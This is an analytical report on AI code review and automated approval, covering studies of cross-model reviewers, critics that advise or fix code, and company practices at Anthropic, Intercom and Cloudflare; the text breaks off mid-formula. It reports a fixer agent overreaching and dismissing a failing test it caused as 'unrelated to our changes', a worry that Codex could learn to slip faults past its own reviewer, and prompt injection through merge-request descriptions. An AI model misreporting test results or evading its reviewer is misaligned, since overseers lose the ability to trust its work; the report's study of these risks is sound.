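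Song (2026) tried to measure the value of a different model more directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, a mixture of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing this material. The test material and the Opus-only reviews come from Song's earlier preprints, which have not gone through peer review. Song acknowledges that the records of those reviews do not include the raw output.

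A different model may still make the same errors. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples and largely found the same bugs. In 19 samples, none found anything. Adding a second model's comments to Claude Haiku 4.5's produced more false alarms but caught few additional bugs. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models, so this problem may persist as models improve.

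Even when a model notices the relevant details, it may judge its own work too kindly, a bias that researchers call self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but mostly because those answers were better. The preference was harmful when the model's own answer was wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were more likely to prefer their wrong answer. This matters more for code review than the average does, because a reviewer's main job is to catch the writer's mistakes. Letting the model reason at length before judging reduced the bias, which is another reason not to cut the review budget too far.

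Hiding who wrote the code might also help. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of requirements for stories. When nothing showed who had chosen a set, the models did not favor their own, but they scored a set higher when it was labeled as theirs, even if the label was false. Nobody knows whether this carries over to code. But Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could identify many of Codex's pull requests by a link to Codex in the description, which the Codex reviewer can also read when it checks the purpose of a change. Removing such links before review would be an easy precaution.

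In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the Codex reviewer showed no obvious leniency toward Codex's own code in the number of comments it left. It reviewed 54.1% of the Codex-written pull requests in which they detected an AI review. It left an average of 0.89 comments on Codex's pull requests and 0.91 on those by other coding agents. But the pull requests differed in size, language and project, and we can't tell from the number of comments which were correct or what the reviewer missed.

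OpenAI also worries that Codex could learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer. This could happen without deliberate deception if training favoured faults that the reviewer tends to miss. OpenAI cannot measure this directly, so it compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex-written and human-written pull requests. So far, it considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. But fewer comments on Codex's code could mean either that the code had improved or that Codex had learned to get mistakes past the reviewer.

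A better test would use code with known faults. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose inserting bugs and security flaws into realistic pull requests, then comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one. Some of the code should contain mistakes that Codex made itself, because inserted bugs may not be the kind it tends to miss.

### When the reviewer finds nothing

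According to OpenAI, the reviewer leaves no comments on 64% of the pull requests that Codex writes by itself. Authors could easily mistake this for approval, when the reviewer may have missed a problem, or found one and left it out as too minor or too uncertain. Because OpenAI chose to favour precision, the reviewer's comments are more trustworthy, but a lack of comments is less reassuring.

Trębacz said in her talk that people were already starting to rely on the reviewer and might assume that its thumbs-up means the code is safe to deploy. She did not think missed problems were a prominent issue yet, but said OpenAI needed to keep monitoring them. The temptation to rely on the reviewer has probably grown since then. Srikanth reports that weekly pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, leaving people less time to examine each one.

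OpenAI still presents Codex as an additional reviewer and expects teams to keep their tests, branch protections and required approvals. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

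## Imbue's experiment: agents that act on a critic's comments

A false alarm wastes some of a developer's attention. If an agent acts on it instead, the change can make the code worse, perhaps without anyone noticing. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it, and a third changed it in response to the review.

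Imbue, which makes tools for coding agents, selected 175 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro and used subsets of them for different tests. The results it describes come from Ansible, a program for administering computers, and qutebrowser, a web browser. Each task went through three stages:

1. The implementer, a Claude Code agent, tried to solve the task within 200 turns and one hour.
2. The reviewer commented on the patch. This was either Anthropic's Claude Code Review, which gives long explanations, or Vet.
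3. The fixer, another Claude Code agent, received the patch and the comments and changed the code.

The agents worked in separate sandboxes and shared no conversation. In the main comparison's four configurations, the fixer used either Claude Opus or the weaker Claude Sonnet and received either full comments or short summaries. Imbue ran the tests four times each on the implementer's patch and the fixer's patch, and kept each patch's lowest score. The difference between the two scores measures the combined effect of the review and the fix.

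The average score did not change significantly, and more than 70% of trials showed no change at all. In one Ansible task, the implementer's code passed 22 of 23 tests, Claude Code Review found two problems, and all four fixers' versions passed all 23. In a qutebrowser task, Vet flagged code that never recorded that its setup was complete and so repeated the setup at every call. The fixer corrected this, but no test measured the improvement. Imbue expects such improvements to accumulate in a real codebase, though the tests would also have missed any harm of the same kind.

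### Fifteen patches that already worked

To isolate the harm from acting on a critic's comments, Imbue took 15 patches that passed every test, had Vet review them, and had fixers act on the results. Their scores could only stay the same or fall. Vet raised issues in 8 of the patches. Six were requests for more tests, and two concerned possible errors. One patch was worse after the fixes.

One regression among the eight patches with comments is too little data to estimate a rate, since the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 53%. Imbue also makes Vet, so it has an interest in the result. In *Vet*, Laack promotes the tool as catching more relevant issues than other tools do.

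Imbue's first example is a regression in qutebrowser, though Imbue doesn't say whether it is the one from the 15. The browser scaled hue percentages wrongly when reading colours. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, so its percentages need a different scale from those of red, green and blue. Opus's patch corrected this and passed all the tests. Vet then flagged that the patch added no regression tests, and requested some that covered percentages and boundary values.

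Sonnet added the tests, but it also rewrote the rounding, which nobody had asked for. When it ran the test suite, the test for `rgba(255, 255, 255, 1.0)`, opaque white, failed. Sonnet called the failure "unrelated to our changes" and submitted the code. The new rounding had caused the failure, which may have looked unrelated because that colour is not written with a hue.

Vet correctly commented that the patch lacked tests, so a more precise reviewer would not have prevented this regression. The fixer went beyond the comment, which Imbue calls overreach and describes as a common pattern in the regressions it saw.

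### Longer comments, larger changes

In another case, Opus had reorganised the way Ansible uses SELinux, a Linux security system, and its code passed 16 of 17 tests. Claude Code Review reported a memory leak, a doubled full stop and some unused code. Sonnet dealt with all three in four lines when given a summary of these comments, and the code still passed 16 tests. With the full comments, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the number of tests passed fell to 8.

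All nine tests of the new behaviour failed after the larger change, so the eight passes must be the eight older tests, one of which had failed before. Sonnet may have broken the new behaviour, or it may only have moved or renamed something the new tests relied on. Some of SWE-bench Pro's tests are too strict in this way, so a lower score does not always mean worse code.

Over 64 trials on 16 tasks, Imbue counted the lines each fixer changed.

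| Fixer and comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus, summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet, full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet, summary | 19 | 160 |

A single trial accounts for almost half of Sonnet's average with full comments. Assuming 16 trials per row, Sonnet's averages without the largest trial in each row would be about 26 and 10 lines, so the difference does not depend on that one trial. Imbue thinks the long explanations gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach.

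### When a second pass is worth having

A review-and-fix step rescues some failures and spoils some successes. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *p* is the share of tasks the agent fails by itself, *r* is the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of successes that it spoils. The intervention helps only if

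*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

When an agent already solves most of its tasks, the fixer has few failures to repair and many correct solutions it could break. If the fixer's true rate of breaking correct solutions were one in 15 and the implementer solved 80% of its tasks, the fixer would have to repair about 27% of the failures to break even.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* reports the counts needed to apply this formula to programming problems. Its reviewers also rewrote the solutions themselves.

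| Writer and reviewer | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Break-even failure rate | Writer's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, reviewed by Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 7% | 28% |
| Codex, reviewed by Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 10% | 28% |
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 9% | 9% |
| Claude, reviewed by Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 29% | 9% |

If its rates of repair and damage had stayed the same, Codex would have repaired more solutions than it broke for a writer that failed more than 29% of the time. The estimate is rough because Claude failed only ten problems. In one of the 13 broken solutions, Codex replaced a working method for finding medians with a different data structure and got it wrong. From the cases they read, the researchers suspect that Codex helps when it repairs one detail and does harm when it rewrites the solution, but they did not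 count rewrites.

Making a model less eager to find bugs doesn't remove the trade-off between repairing incorrect programs and breaking correct ones. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), models that were asked to repeatedly find and fix bugs broke correct programs and got only a minority of the incorrect ones to pass. The researchers also found a pattern in a model's internal activity that coincided with its decision that code was buggy. Strengthening the pattern made the model edit more, which increased both repairs and damage, and weakening it reduced both.

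### A critic that advises during the work

All these reviewers judged code only after it was finished. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained a small critic to advise an agent while it works. The agent is frozen, meaning its weights never change. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the trajectory so far and writes a short note, which the agent reads before its next step.

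To get training data, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 advise the agent CWM-32B on 500 tasks. Opus checked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or losing sight of the goal. They told it to assume the agent was on track unless there was clear evidence otherwise, and never to suggest specific code. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,532 examples to imitate Opus's advice. For the two Qwen agents in the table, the training data also included advice given to one of them.

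| Share of SWE-bench Verified solved | CWM-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 29.2% | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| Small critic, untrained | 29.2% | 10.4% | 20.6% |
| Small critic, trained | 33.0% | 14.8% | 25.2% |
| Opus 4.6 as critic | 51.4% | 27.4% | 38.2% |

The gains come from the training, since the untrained critic made almost no difference. On Qwen3-Next, the trained critic also reduced the total cost from 11 cents to 4 cents per task because the agent finished sooner. Each result comes from one run, and the table shows each critic's result at the better of the two intervals. With advice every ten steps, the gain on Qwen3-32B is 3.4 points instead of 5.2. All three agents fail most of the tasks, so a critic has much more room to improve their results than it would with a current agent.

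In one successful case, an agent kept using a command that inserted duplicate copies of a method into a Django file. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to edit the file another way. Ten steps later, the agent submitted a correct patch.

When Opus could prescribe code as well, CWM-32B solved 65.0% of the tasks, partly because Opus was writing the solutions itself. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks, at least 30% of the submitted lines were copied from Opus, compared with one task when Opus gave only general advice. Detailed advice also misled the agent when Opus did not settle on one approach. On a Sphinx task, Opus suggested either changing the existing code or adding a new class. The agent chose the class, wrote 46 lines around it and failed.

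The trained critic also did harm. On CWM-32B, the share of runs stuck in a loop rose from 13.6% to 31.0%, and the average run grew from 42 to 72 steps. In one Django task, the critic intervened 13 times, repeatedly commenting that the agent was stuck and pointing to the same part of the code, and the agent stopped acting on the advice. Gandhi and colleagues explain that training taught the critic to reproduce Opus's words but didn't penalize it when those words didn't help.

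The overall score doesn't show much of this damage, because the system reruns a task without the critic if the advised agent submits nothing. With CWM-32B, it reran 150 of the 500 tasks. The comparison without a critic also allowed a second run. The paper says that the agent alone "resolved" 126 of those 150 tasks, but it solved only about 146 of all 500, so the 126 is probably a count of submitted patches.

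Vasudev and colleagues found worse damage outside programming. Their critic predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On multi-step research questions, one agent's success rate fell by about 26 points. Another agent solved 57% alone, 51% with the critic and 49% with interruptions at random moments, so the interruptions seem to have caused most of the harm. Nearly all of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps. Even perfect prediction of failures would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 points, while always choosing the better of two finished attempts would have raised it by 7 to 11. Best-of-K selection is therefore the safer use of a critic when a team can run a second attempt.

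### Which precautions have evidence behind them

Imbue's original prompt told the fixer to fix the issues in the comments. Imbue also tested softer prompts that let the fixer decline, telling it to act only when confident or to skip anything it could not fix safely. All of the softer prompts reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its worst regressions, but they made little difference to Opus.

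An agent with permission to decline may skip real problems. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 tasks in which the reported bug was already gone. Agents tended to edit the code anyway. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped somewhat, but they then also left partly fixed bugs alone. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models likewise wrote fixes for bugs that the researchers had already repaired. On ordinary tasks, prompts meant to guard against misreading the issue left solve rates about the same (65.2% and 64.8% for Claude).

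There is also some experimental support for requiring evidence with each comment, provided the evidence can be run. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often rejected correct functions, and did so more often when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. A written explanation is therefore not enough, but running both the original code and the proposed fix against tests reduced these false rejections. The study used short functions and mostly older models, and the method needs tests that can tell the two versions apart.

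In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair programs with small edits, and report better repair accuracy and less rewriting. Such training might reduce overreach, but they did not test it on review comments. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without an intervention to estimate *p*, *r* and *d*. Their pilot correctly predicted a small gain in a simulated household, where the agent failed 89% of the time and the break-even rate was 82%. They warn that such estimates probably don't carry over to other kinds of task, so a software team would need its own pilot.

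Rerunning the tests after every fix is sensible, but none of these experiments tested a rule that automatically rejects any fix that breaks a previously passing test. In the qutebrowser case, Sonnet reran the tests and then dismissed the failure. The rule would have blocked that fix because the agent could not have overruled it. It would still have accepted the 113-line Ansible change if it ran only the older tests, since all eight passed.

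A limit on the size of a fix might have caught that change, since 113 lines is a lot for a memory leak, a typo and some unused code. Nobody tested such a limit, or a rule that stops a critic from repeating advice the agent has ignored. Imbue's suggestion that people take over the comments a fixer skips is also untested. It would not have helped with the colour bug, because the fixer did too much after acting on every comment.

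## Anthropic, Intercom and Cloudflare: deciding which changes need a person

Anthropic, Intercom and Cloudflare use critics on software that customers depend on, and each lets a critic approve some changes. Intercom makes customer-service software, and Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects websites. A mistake could therefore affect customers, whereas a spoiled patch in Imbue's experiment did no damage because the tasks came from a benchmark. All three companies publish figures on how well this works, but nobody outside them seems to have checked the figures, and Anthropic sells the tool it is reporting on.

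### How a change reaches the users of Claude Code

Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how that code is reviewed. A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, gives more detail on several steps. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to add a new way of displaying search results.

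1. Claude writes the code, runs the tests and the build, and shows the output. Another agent, which has not seen the first one's work, reads the diff.
2. The engineer or Claude opens a pull request, which starts the required tests on every platform. Any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, reading the change against the whole repository and its stated purpose. Other agents, the verifiers, vote on each finding. The reviewer posts only findings that enough of them support, and it leaves out remarks that concern style alone.
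4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge until somebody fixes the problem or closes the thread with a reason.
5. A classifier reads the change and decides whether it needs approval from no person, one or two.
6. A merge queue reruns all the checks on the latest shared code with the change added, because two changes can each pass alone and still break the program together.
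7. The new display usually starts behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get it first, then users on the "latest" release channel, then those on the "stable" one.
8. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble. They can switch off the flag, release a repair or revert the change.

### Who approves a change and who answers for it

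The approval step follows these tiers, according to @IT.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features only employees use, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caches, the auto-updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two | Two |

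Another classifier can require human review even when the tier does not. Changes to some parts of the codebase always need review, regardless of the classifiers' output. These fixed rules help because a classifier is a learned critic too, and it can misclassify a risky change as safe.

The team's norm is "You land it, you own it". Whoever merges a small or medium change normally fixes it if it fails, whether or not anyone else approved it. After an incident, the team asks which layer of checks should have caught the fault, instead of looking for a person to blame.

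Osmani, Lunt and Wang want most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents. They count human approvals, human comments and time spent waiting for people, and track the rates of reverts and incidents as a safeguard. Rates are a weak safeguard when volume is growing, because if merges double and the incident rate stays level, users experience twice as many incidents.

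Anthropic's customers have only recently been able to copy the approval step. The public version of the reviewer reports findings but does not approve or block pull requests, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*. In November 2026 the company released Claude Ship, which can also approve changes under a policy that the customer writes in plain language. If GitHub's automatic merging is turned on, a change can be merged without human involvement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). Anthropic warns that Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues."

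Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes a change that went through Ship at Anthropic. A customer had misunderstood documentation about which usage data an administrator's key could retrieve. A product manager asked about a fix, Claude opened a pull request, and it merged that evening. The change was very low-risk, and a documentation reviewer had also approved it.

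### What several checks add up to

Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that each layer misses some problems but few get through all of them. Whether that is true depends on how much the layers' mistakes overlap.

Suppose a program has 100 faults. The tests miss 20% of them, and a review agent misses 30%. If the two fail independently, the agent misses 30% of the 20 faults that got past the tests, so 6 reach users. If the agent misses everything the tests miss, all 20 reach users, just as they would without the agent. A team can't tell from the overall 30% which case it is in, so it has to measure the agent's miss rate on the faults that the tests missed.

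The range gets much wider with more layers. Six checks that each miss 30% of faults would together miss 0.07% if their misses were independent, but still 30% if they all missed the same faults.

At Anthropic, Claude writes the code, rereads it, looks for bugs and votes on the findings. These checks probably miss many of the same bugs, since models from one family tend to share errors. Running the code on several platforms and having employees use it should catch different ones. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes the same risk when one model approves another's work. For high-risk changes, it proposes other kinds of evidence, such as static analysis, tests written by people and a trial release to a few users.

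The verifiers' votes mainly reduce false alarms. They cannot catch a bug that the agents missed, and they will sometimes discard a real one. If the agents find 80% of the bugs and the vote keeps 90% of those, the author sees 72% of the bugs. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, Anthropic said in March 2026 that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That measure counts a finding as correct if no engineer objects, and it leaves out missed bugs.

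One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. Engineers traced the passages that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% of that code had been there since the first review. The reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time, so any single pass must have missed many of them.

After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the share needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. Those figures would also improve if the reviewer reported fewer real problems, so the team tracks the share of known bugs the reviewer finds. These bugs come from past changes that caused incidents or had to be reverted, and engineers who know the code have confirmed each one.

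This test set is well chosen because every fault in it got past all the checks in place at the time. But the team also uses it to compare prompts and models. If the team keeps the ones that score best, the score will gradually come to overstate how well they catch new faults.

### Twice the merges and a lower revert rate

Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the revert rate fell by over 40%.

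Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. If merges had exactly doubled by September and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, as claimed, the team would have merged 2,000 and reverted 60, or 3%. The number of reverts would have risen by a fifth. In general, if merges grow by a factor *m* and the revert rate falls by a share *d*, the number of reverts changes by a factor of *m*(1 − *d*), here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. When merges double, the number of reverts falls only if the rate more than halves. Both published figures are minimums, so the real factor could be higher or lower than 1.2.

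Getting twice as much work done with a fifth more reverts may be a good trade-off. It is harder to tell whether the reviews contributed to that result. In each of the invented cases below, the revert rate falls by at least 40% without any improvement in review.

| What the team does | Merged | Reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, for comparison | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Adds 1,000 simple changes, of which 1% fail | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% |
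| Splits every change in two, with any fault in one half | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
| Doubles its output, and repairs 40 of 100 faulty changes with a new change | 2,040 | 60 | 2.9% |
| Doubles its output, and has so far noticed 60 of 100 faulty changes | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% |

Several of these could easily have happened at once. Agents make small changes easy to produce. The team's process includes fixing forward (repairing a fault with a further change) and switching off flags, and neither necessarily counts as a revert. Also, when the post appeared on 15 October, a change merged in September had had at most six weeks to cause trouble, while one merged in June had had up to nineteen. Counting reverts within a fixed period after each merge would remove this last bias.

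Past faults in Claude Code have taken a long time to find. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #8* lists three from the spring of 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March and restored it 34 days later, on 7 April. A bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, and a harmful instruction in the system prompt lasted 4 days. A count of reverts in the first two weeks after a merge would have included only the system prompt change.

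There was also no control group. Newer models may have written better code in September than in June, and may also have reviewed it better, as the newer model did in Yang and colleagues' tests. The figures do make it unlikely that moving most of the review to machines let through many obvious faults, because the revert rate would probably have gone up.

A proper trial would send a random half of the low-risk changes to a person and let the other half merge without human review. It would need roughly 7,700 changes in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between revert rates of 1% and 1.5%. Anthropic is unusually well placed to run such a trial, because its main codebase, which is separate from Claude Code's, took in more than 30,000 changes a day by September.

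Customers can do something similar on a smaller scale. Anthropic recommends that most of them start Claude Ship's approvals in an observe-only mode. If people still review every change during that period, a team can count the faults they find in changes Claude would have approved.

### Intercom's reviewer refuses large changes

Intercom merges just over 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases on an AI's approval with no human reviewer, according to its *AI is approving our pull requests*. Vercel, a web-hosting company, merges 58% of pull requests in its largest monorepo without human review, according to Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

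Intercom's review agent divides the work among sub-agents. One judges the description of the problem, another checks that the code matches the description, and others look at safety, logic and the company's own practices. If a change is too large, complex or broad, the agent will not approve it and the author has to break it up. Any engineer can ask for a human review at any time. The person who ships a change watches it go live and remains accountable for it.

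The size limit makes sense because small changes are easier to understand and undo. Review agents may also examine large changes less thoroughly. ITPro reports that Anthropic's reviewer finds an average of 7.5 problems in pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in pull requests of fewer than 50. That is at most 0.75 problems per hundred lines in the large pull requests and more than one in the small ones, though large changes may just contain more repetitive code. However, an author or an agent could split a risky change into several pieces that each look harmless and fall under the limit.

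Intercom started with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of them, but a pilot that small could detect only a large increase in faults. With no reverts in 100 pull requests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Intercom puts the revert rate for AI-written backend code at 0.53%, and at that rate a batch of 100 would contain no reverts 59% of the time.

Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend code and 5.39% of human-written backend code. For the frontend, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures compare code by who wrote it, not by who approved it, although Intercom presents them as evidence for automated approval. Agents had a part in over 93% of pull requests, and the AI approved only about 19% without a person, so people must have helped review roughly four-fifths of the agents' work. The people who still write code by hand may also be doing the hardest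 jobs, which would raise their revert rate.

Intercom also points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. That is bound to be true when people approve every change. It shows that human reviewers miss faults, but not that AI reviewers miss fewer.

A better sign is that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two-thirds. Customers would feel total downtime, and splitting changes into smaller ones wouldn't reduce it by itself. But faster recovery would reduce it, even if just as many faults got through.

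Intercom acknowledges that review has limits. It does not expect the revert rate to stay at zero, and it says that most of its largest outages came from infrastructure, unexpected use by customers or other companies' failures. It also brought in its auditors early to check whether its records of AI approvals meet compliance standards, though good records help people investigate bad approvals without making them less likely.

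### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven specialist agents for areas such as security, performance, documentation and the company's engineering rules. A coordinator removes duplicate and speculative findings and checks uncertain ones against the source code. The agents run on models from several developers, so they may share fewer errors than agents that all run on one family of models. But the coordinator can still drop a real problem that a specialist found.

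The size of a change determines how many agents read it. A change of up to 10 lines gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, one of up to 100 lines gets four agents, and anything larger gets all of them. A change that touches more than 50 files, or any file whose path looks related to security, always gets all of them. The coordinator then decides as follows.

| Findings | Decision |
|---|---|
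| None, or trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Suggestions, or some warnings with no risk to live systems | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that form a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| Anything critical, or a danger to live systems | Block the merge |

Cloudflare therefore escalates changes based on what its agents find, whereas Anthropic's tiers depend on what the change touches. This matters when the critics miss something. At Anthropic, a change to the auto-updater goes to a person even if every critic passes it. Under Cloudflare's table, a change with a serious fault is approved if no agent notices the fault.

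A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the agents found. Engineers did this on 288 of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), or 0.6%, in the 30 days to 9 April 2026. This rate is weak evidence of accuracy, though Cloudflare is proudest of it, because only a blocked merge request needs an override. If the system blocked 5% of merge requests, for example, engineers overrode about 12% of the blocks. A developer can also reply "won't fix", and the system will treat the finding as resolved.

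The system is fast and cheap. The median review takes 3 minutes and 39 seconds. At $1.19 per review and 2.7 reviews per merge request, reviewing the average merge request costs a little over $3. Cloudflare gives no revert or incident rate, so we can't tell how often the approvals were right. It also says that the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but the code-quality reviewer's share in its own table is 8.6%.

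People also have a reason to manipulate a critic that can approve code. Anyone who writes the description of a merge request can put instructions to the coordinator in it. Cloudflare strips from the description any tags that separate the parts of the coordinator's prompt, so that the coordinator doesn't mistake the description for another part of the prompt. That would not protect against a description that gives a false but convincing account of the change.

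Cloudflare says the system does not replace human review, "at least not yet with today's models". The agents often lack the context to tell why a system was designed the way it was, or whether a change takes it in the right direction. They can flag a change to an interface but can't confirm that every program using it has been updated. They also struggle with faults that depend on the exact timing of events.

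### Sorting changes by risk

A simple calculation shows when it is worth asking for a person. Suppose a share *q* of changes is still faulty after the automated checks, a person would catch a share *c* of those, each fault that reaches users costs *H* hours, and a review takes *T* hours. A human review is worth its time if

*q* × *c* × *H* > *T*.

If 1% of changes are faulty, a person catches 30% of those, and reading a change takes 10 minutes, then reviewing 1,000 changes takes 167 hours and catches three faults. That is worthwhile only if a fault would waste more than about 56 hours. A mistake in the documentation rarely would, but a broken auto-updater could waste thousands of hours. Anthropic's tiers seem to follow this logic, since its sensitive areas are places where a mistake would do a lot of damage, not only places where one is likely.

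Sorting code changes by predicted risk predates AI approval. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on past changes at Meta to predict which new ones would cause a severe fault. Meta wanted to catch a large share of these faults by holding back the small share of changes predicted to be riskiest.

Sending the riskiest changes to people makes automated approval of the rest look good, regardless of how well the critic judges them. Suppose the riskiest 10% of changes contain half of the faults. The other 90% then have a fault rate one ninth as high, before any review. Meta's RADAR system approves low-risk changes automatically. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that these changes are reverted at one third the rate of other changes. Sorting alone could produce a gap of that size. A fair comparison would be between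 the changes RADAR approved and similar low-risk changes that people reviewed.

The number of changed lines is a poor basis for deciding which changes need a person. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon Prime Video, found that it was a noisy predictor of risk and that the structural complexity of the code was a much stronger one. Even the study's best model missed about one risky change in six.

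Even a very small change can be risky. Intercom's agent flagged a one-line edit to on-screen text, and the engineers assumed the agent was mistaken, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. The agent caught the problem because it follows the effects of every change, however small, through the codebase. Anthropic's table puts wording in the lowest tier, and Cloudflare would normally give a one-line change to its smallest team of agents.

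### Rollback as a safeguard

Sorting changes matters less if a team can undo its mistakes quickly. At Intercom, code reaches customers an average of 12 minutes after merging, and restoring an earlier version takes just under two minutes, according to Intercom's *Doing the right thing when things go wrong*. Its engineers learn to "roll back first, fix forward later", because a known earlier version is safer than a hurried repair.

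The damage from a fault depends on how long people take to notice it and how long they take to undo it. If a crash sets off an alarm after five minutes and the rollback takes two, the fault lasts seven minutes. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning, the problem lasted 34 days, and an instant rollback would have made almost no difference. The product had become somewhat worse without crashing, and users blamed the model. Intercom watches measures such as the number of replies its AI agent gives customers, which will reveal a sudden failure but may not reveal that the replies have become less helpful.

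Rollback also can't retrieve leaked data or always restore what a faulty change deleted, and Intercom acknowledges that it doesn't work for every data problem. A fault in an auto-updater may stop users from receiving the repair. Changes that could cause these problems need more checking before the merge, even if the team can reverse other mistakes quickly.

There seems to be no public account of an outage traced to a change that only an AI had approved. The three faults in Claude Code come closest, but there is no evidence that only a critic approved the changes that caused them. I don't find this very reassuring, because the practice is new and companies that know of such failures have little reason to publish them. Intercom labels every pull request that its AI approves, so it could report how often those changes failed compared with human-approved changes of similar size and risk.

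Anthropic does not yet have a circuit breaker, a rule that would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. According to @IT, the team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person. It would react quickly to crashes, but it would not react to a fault like the 34-day one until somebody noticed the fault.

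## Human review at a company where agents write more of the code

Anthropic, Intercom and Cloudflare all reported on themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the internal records of an unnamed company, and none of the company's employees took part in the analysis. The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the research and development staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure.

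The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

### How much of the doubling came from AI

The records cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers who adopted AI early were already more productive, so comparing users with non-users would exaggerate AI's effect. He and colleagues instead used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared each developer with their own earlier months and used 113 developers who never adopted the main AI tools to estimate what would have changed anyway. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while non-users go from 10 to 11. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and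 the non-users' by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36.

The basic model is

log(*y*) = α + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × Post + error,

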